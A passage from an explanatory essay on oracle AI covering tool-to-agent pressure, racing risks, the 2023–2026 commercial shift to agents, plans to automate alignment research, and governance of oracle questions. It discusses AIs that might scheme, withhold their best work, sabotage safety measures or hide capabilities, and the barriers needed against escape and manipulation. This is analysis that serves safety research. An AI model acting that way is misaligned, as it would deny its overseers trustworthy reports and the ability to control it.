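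The gap between the oracle's answer and a running system is wider if the answer is a recipe for training a neural network. Two runs of the same recipe with different random starting values produce different networks. The team needs either a proof that covers every network the recipe could produce or a way to check the finished network, which nobody can read line by line.

The system may also run in an environment that differs from the plan. In some security tests, a misconfigured environment left Anthropic's models online. A proof that assumed isolation would have been valid but useless there.

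Owners of any large system keep correcting and extending it, and each new version needs a new proof. If only the oracle can write these proofs, people will depend on the oracle for as long as the friendly AI runs, and the oracle's restrictions have to last just as long.

### Finishing in time

An oracle that stays in its box doesn't stop another group from building an AI that won't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team's design has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and that each year there is a 20% chance that somebody else builds a disastrous AI, which a working friendly AI would prevent. If another year of checking would lower the design's own risk to 10%, waiting leaves a total risk of

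20% + 80% × 10% = 28%,

so the team should wait. If the year would lower the design's risk only to 30%, the total is 44%, and a team that cared about nothing but safety would launch at once. Other teams can reason the same way, and their hurry raises everybody's 20%. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also discussed this kind of racing in 2012.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a project whose AI does safety research as well as the best human experts. The project could still fail for lack of time, computing power or staff. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush this research while AI systems are rapidly improving AI, so people would still need to hold back the development of more capable systems.

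### Why owners would loosen the restrictions

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs limited to giving information will lose to agents on both cost and intelligence. The argument about cost uses Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process speeds up when part of it gets faster. If human review takes a fraction f of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/f times as fast. In Gwern's example of computerised share trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay, the system can never run more than twice as fast. Similarly, an oracle project whose staff spend one week in ten reading answers can speed up at most tenfold, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival who stops reading them.

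Human review may also stop helping. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from exploiting the humans' mistakes, even ones as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

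Gwern argues that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so with enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, it should match a tool at every task. It should also beat the tool wherever an action is useful, such as running an experiment to settle a question. This argument doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage is. One reply is that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training a large model to predict fixed data, with the agent added on top. If so, an oracle need not be much less intelligent than an agent, but its owners could also turn it into an agent with little work.

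A correct answer can give people a reason to loosen the oracle's limits. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that has to find the best plan using its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. If asked how to finish a friendly AI sooner, an honest oracle might recommend that the project give the oracle access to its computers, even if the oracle has no wish to escape.

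### From chatbots to agents, 2023 to 2026

Gwern's prediction fits what happened to commercial language models. When OpenAI announced its first tools for ChatGPT in *ChatGPT plugins* (March 2023), it noted that a language model by itself can only emit text. OpenAI's own tools added only limited abilities. The web browser could read pages but not submit forms, and code that the model wrote ran on a machine without internet access. OpenAI thought running code offline was "the right initial tradeoff", although it restricted what the code could do.

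In October 2024, Anthropic announced a public test of a model that could look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). It scored only 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which could fill in forms and place orders on websites (VentureBeat, *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*). That month Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, predicted that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you" (AI Magazine, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent for Enterprise Users*).

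In July, OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own virtual computer. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and larger number of users raised the overall risk. The agent had to ask permission before making a purchase, needed supervision to send email, and was trained to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI also said it would keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. Removing a limit improved the agent's performance on a spreadsheet benchmark, where it scored 45.5% when it could edit the files directly and 35.3% when it could not.

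*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was advertising GPT-6 Astra as "the world's best computer use model". By November an Anthropic engineer had given Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, according to *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times).

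The change goes well beyond two companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents. In 2024 and 2025, 24 of them were released or gained major new abilities to act. Only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The index grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5. Its *Further Details* puts browser agents at levels 4 and 5, where the user approves or watches and has little chance to step in midway.

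In less than four years, leading products went from reading web pages to working for days on their own. But this is weaker evidence about an oracle project than it looks, because these companies were selling general-purpose products and had not promised to limit them to text. A group that built an oracle for safety might keep that limit longer. It would also lose less by doing so, since a model can write a proof without being able to submit the forms needed to book a flight.

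### The case for stopping at oracles

Steve Byrnes thought competition was a reason to favour oracles. He assumes in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that people can build a capable oracle that answers honestly, and asks whether it would be worth having if agents could outcompete it. He answers that if the oracle is too weak, people can ask it how to build a better one and make each change themselves, and eventually ask it how to build a safe agent.

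Byrnes also argued that a safe agent would not end the competition, because somebody could always make a more effective one by leaving out the safety measures, so people will have to agree at some point not to build the most dangerous systems. Byrnes would allow oracles but not agents, with the rule "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (An AGI is an AI with general human-level ability or more.) Outside inspectors have some chance of verifying compliance with this rule, while a limit on how much impact an agent may have would be vague and much harder to enforce.

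Byrnes also expected the rule to have a practical advantage. A rogue employee might turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one by deleting the code that makes it ask permission, but turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. Later experience is evidence against this. OpenAI began turning a text model into an agent by attaching tools to it, and the master program that Tallinn imagined in 2011 needs only a simple loop.

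Commenters doubted that the rule would hold. One pointed out that people can remain formally in charge while having little influence on decisions, and expected any company or government gaining from upgrades to insist that its system was still too narrow for the rule to apply. Another suggested controlling access to computer chips, because a few plants make them and large collections of them use a lot of electricity. Byrnes conceded that the argument fails if no agreement of either kind is possible, and added a note in 2022 saying that the essay contains errors and no longer reflects current thinking.

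A legislature could still adopt a version of the rule. In 2019 the rule would mostly have preserved existing practice, but now it would outlaw products that many businesses use, unless it applied only to AI systems above some level of ability. Governments can also fund the alternative, as Canada and Germany are doing with Bengio's Scientist AI.

An oracle could be useful even if it never produced a complete design. People could ask it to suggest tests for other groups' agents, find weaknesses in their own security, or propose extra safety measures for the oracle itself. They could try these suggestions one at a time and drop any that failed. Carlsmith similarly argues that AI-assisted safety research, even if it can't solve the problem, might produce evidence of danger that persuades people to hold back. The risk is that companies might use the promise of AI help to justify continuing, and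 that everyone else might become complacent.

### How AI companies plan to automate the research

Automated alignment research, in which AI works out how to make AI safe, is already a key focus of safety work at some AI companies, according to Carlsmith's earlier essay *AI for AI safety*. The leading version uses agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) describes developers handing over a growing share of the research as AI improves. In its opening example, the developers start with agents that write code, run experiments, and design tests to expose other models' faults. The developers confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

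This plan restricts the agents' goals but doesn't limit them to giving answers, because their job includes running experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic had automated some of this work before late 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. They used language models to interpret other models' inner workings, monitor their written reasoning and spot misuse, and Anthropic had built agents that carry out open-ended investigations of new models. Researchers at Anthropic have written that models able to automate much of AI research are plausibly a couple of years away. They want to soon address the risk that such models sabotage safety measures or hide their capabilities, because these models would take on the first autonomous safety projects that others rely on.

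Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating this research safely, depending on how they can judge each kind of work. Some work improves a number, such as a test score. Other work resembles ordinary science or mathematics, where experiments and proofs expose mistakes. A third kind is conceptual, and people can judge it only by thinking about it, as in philosophy. Carlsmith would automate the measurable and scientific work first, then use it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work and detecting hidden aims.

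If the AIs might be scheming, Carlsmith would first look for a different plan. Failing that, people would need very strong checks on the results, ways to stop the AIs from withholding their best work, and barriers against escape and manipulation, much like the precautions for an untrusted oracle. Carlsmith also suggests that systems without long-term goals, or without much knowledge of their own situation, might be able to do some of the research, so an oracle could carry out part of the companies' plan.

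Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, even about AIs that aren't scheming. They argue that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that people can't supervise well, so the plan could produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment, which could lead developers to release a dangerous system by mistake. The disagreement is largely about whether success at measurable research is good evidence that an AI's conceptual judgement is sound. Limiting the AI to text would not prevent a misleading assessment, since the AI would deliver the assessment as text anyway.

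### Who may ask

An oracle that can design a friendly AI can probably also design weapons, or an AI that serves only its owner. A 2012 proposal for governing an oracle was to publish the list of questions and require a supermajority vote.

A vote makes it harder for one person to misuse the oracle. It also guards against manipulation, as long as the voters' mistakes are independent. Suppose a misleading answer has a 20% chance of convincing each of nine council members, and seven must agree before anyone acts on it. The chance that it convinces at least seven is about 1 in 3,200.

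A published list of questions lets outsiders object before anyone asks the oracle. But neither a list nor a vote prevents the people who run the oracle from secretly asking it something else, so an independent body would have to control access and keep the records.

If people publish the answers as well, users with conflicting interests all get the same advice. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, a paper from October 2026, study this with a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A table A gives the defender's payoff for each pair of choices. The defender chooses among the options with probabilities p, and the attacker with probabilities q. The defender's best strategy is the p that guarantees the highest average payoff,

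v = max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq),

and the attacker's best strategy is the q that keeps the defender's payoff down to v. Both players know the table, but in a large game neither may be able to work out these strategies without help. They can solve systems of linear equations, and the attacker can solve every problem that the defender can.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that, for a class that includes almost all such games, the following can't all be true:

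- The AI always gives the defender enough information to find the defender's best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker lacks the information to find the attacker's best strategy.
- Both players receive the same advice and everything needed to interpret it.

The proof starts from the fact that if the advice is public and lets the defender find the best defence, the attacker can find that defence too. That defence reveals which of the defender's options are in use and which attacks work best against them. The attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations.

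For example, suppose two sites are worth 3 and 1, and the defender can guard only one. The best defence is to guard the first site three-quarters of the time. An attacker who learns this knows that the defender guards each site some of the time, and so needs to attack the first site with a probability q that makes the defender's expected loss the same whichever site is guarded. That loss is 1 − q if the defender guards the first site and 3q if the defender guards the second, so q = 1/4.

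Under the theorem, a defender who follows the advice still gets at least v, whatever the attacker knows. In the example, the defender loses 0.75 on average wherever the attacker strikes. Publishing the advice stops defenders from benefiting from the attacker's mistakes. It is most dangerous for people who never follow the advice, since they now face an expert attacker.

The conflict is sharper when the AI supplies facts rather than strategies. Suppose a treasure is in one of two places, each player searches one, and they share it if both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender gets three-quarters on average. If it tells both, the defender gets only half.

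Sometimes the AI can help by choosing which facts to publish. Another of the paper's games has four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. Announcing the situation only when it is one of the first two raises the defender's average from one-half to three-quarters, but announcing it in all four cases doesn't raise the average.

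An informed AI can also harm the side it is trying to help, simply because everyone knows it is there. In a game where the players' interests are not completely opposed, an attacker who can't tell a strong defender from a weak one makes only a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. If an AI is known to announce whenever a defender is strong, the attacker takes silence to mean weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5.

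Mattsson and colleagues see two main ways around the theorem. The first is to find out who is asking, for example by vetting users, as AI companies already do when they first release some of their most capable models. But attackers can pretend to be defenders, and may behave well for a long time to get valuable advice later. The second is to give everyone less than the best advice, but customers don't want to pay for a deliberately weakened product. Vetting an oracle's users would also concentrate power in whoever vets them, which publishing the questions and voting on them were meant to prevent.

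The theorem doesn't show that publishing a friendly-AI design would be a mistake, because people who all want to survive are not in a zero-sum game, and a sound safety proof is good for all of them. But the design would also show how to build a very capable AI, and somebody could keep that part and replace the goals. A project could reduce this risk by publishing the specification for anyone to criticise and showing the full program only to inspectors. Everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors that the proof is about the system that will actually run.
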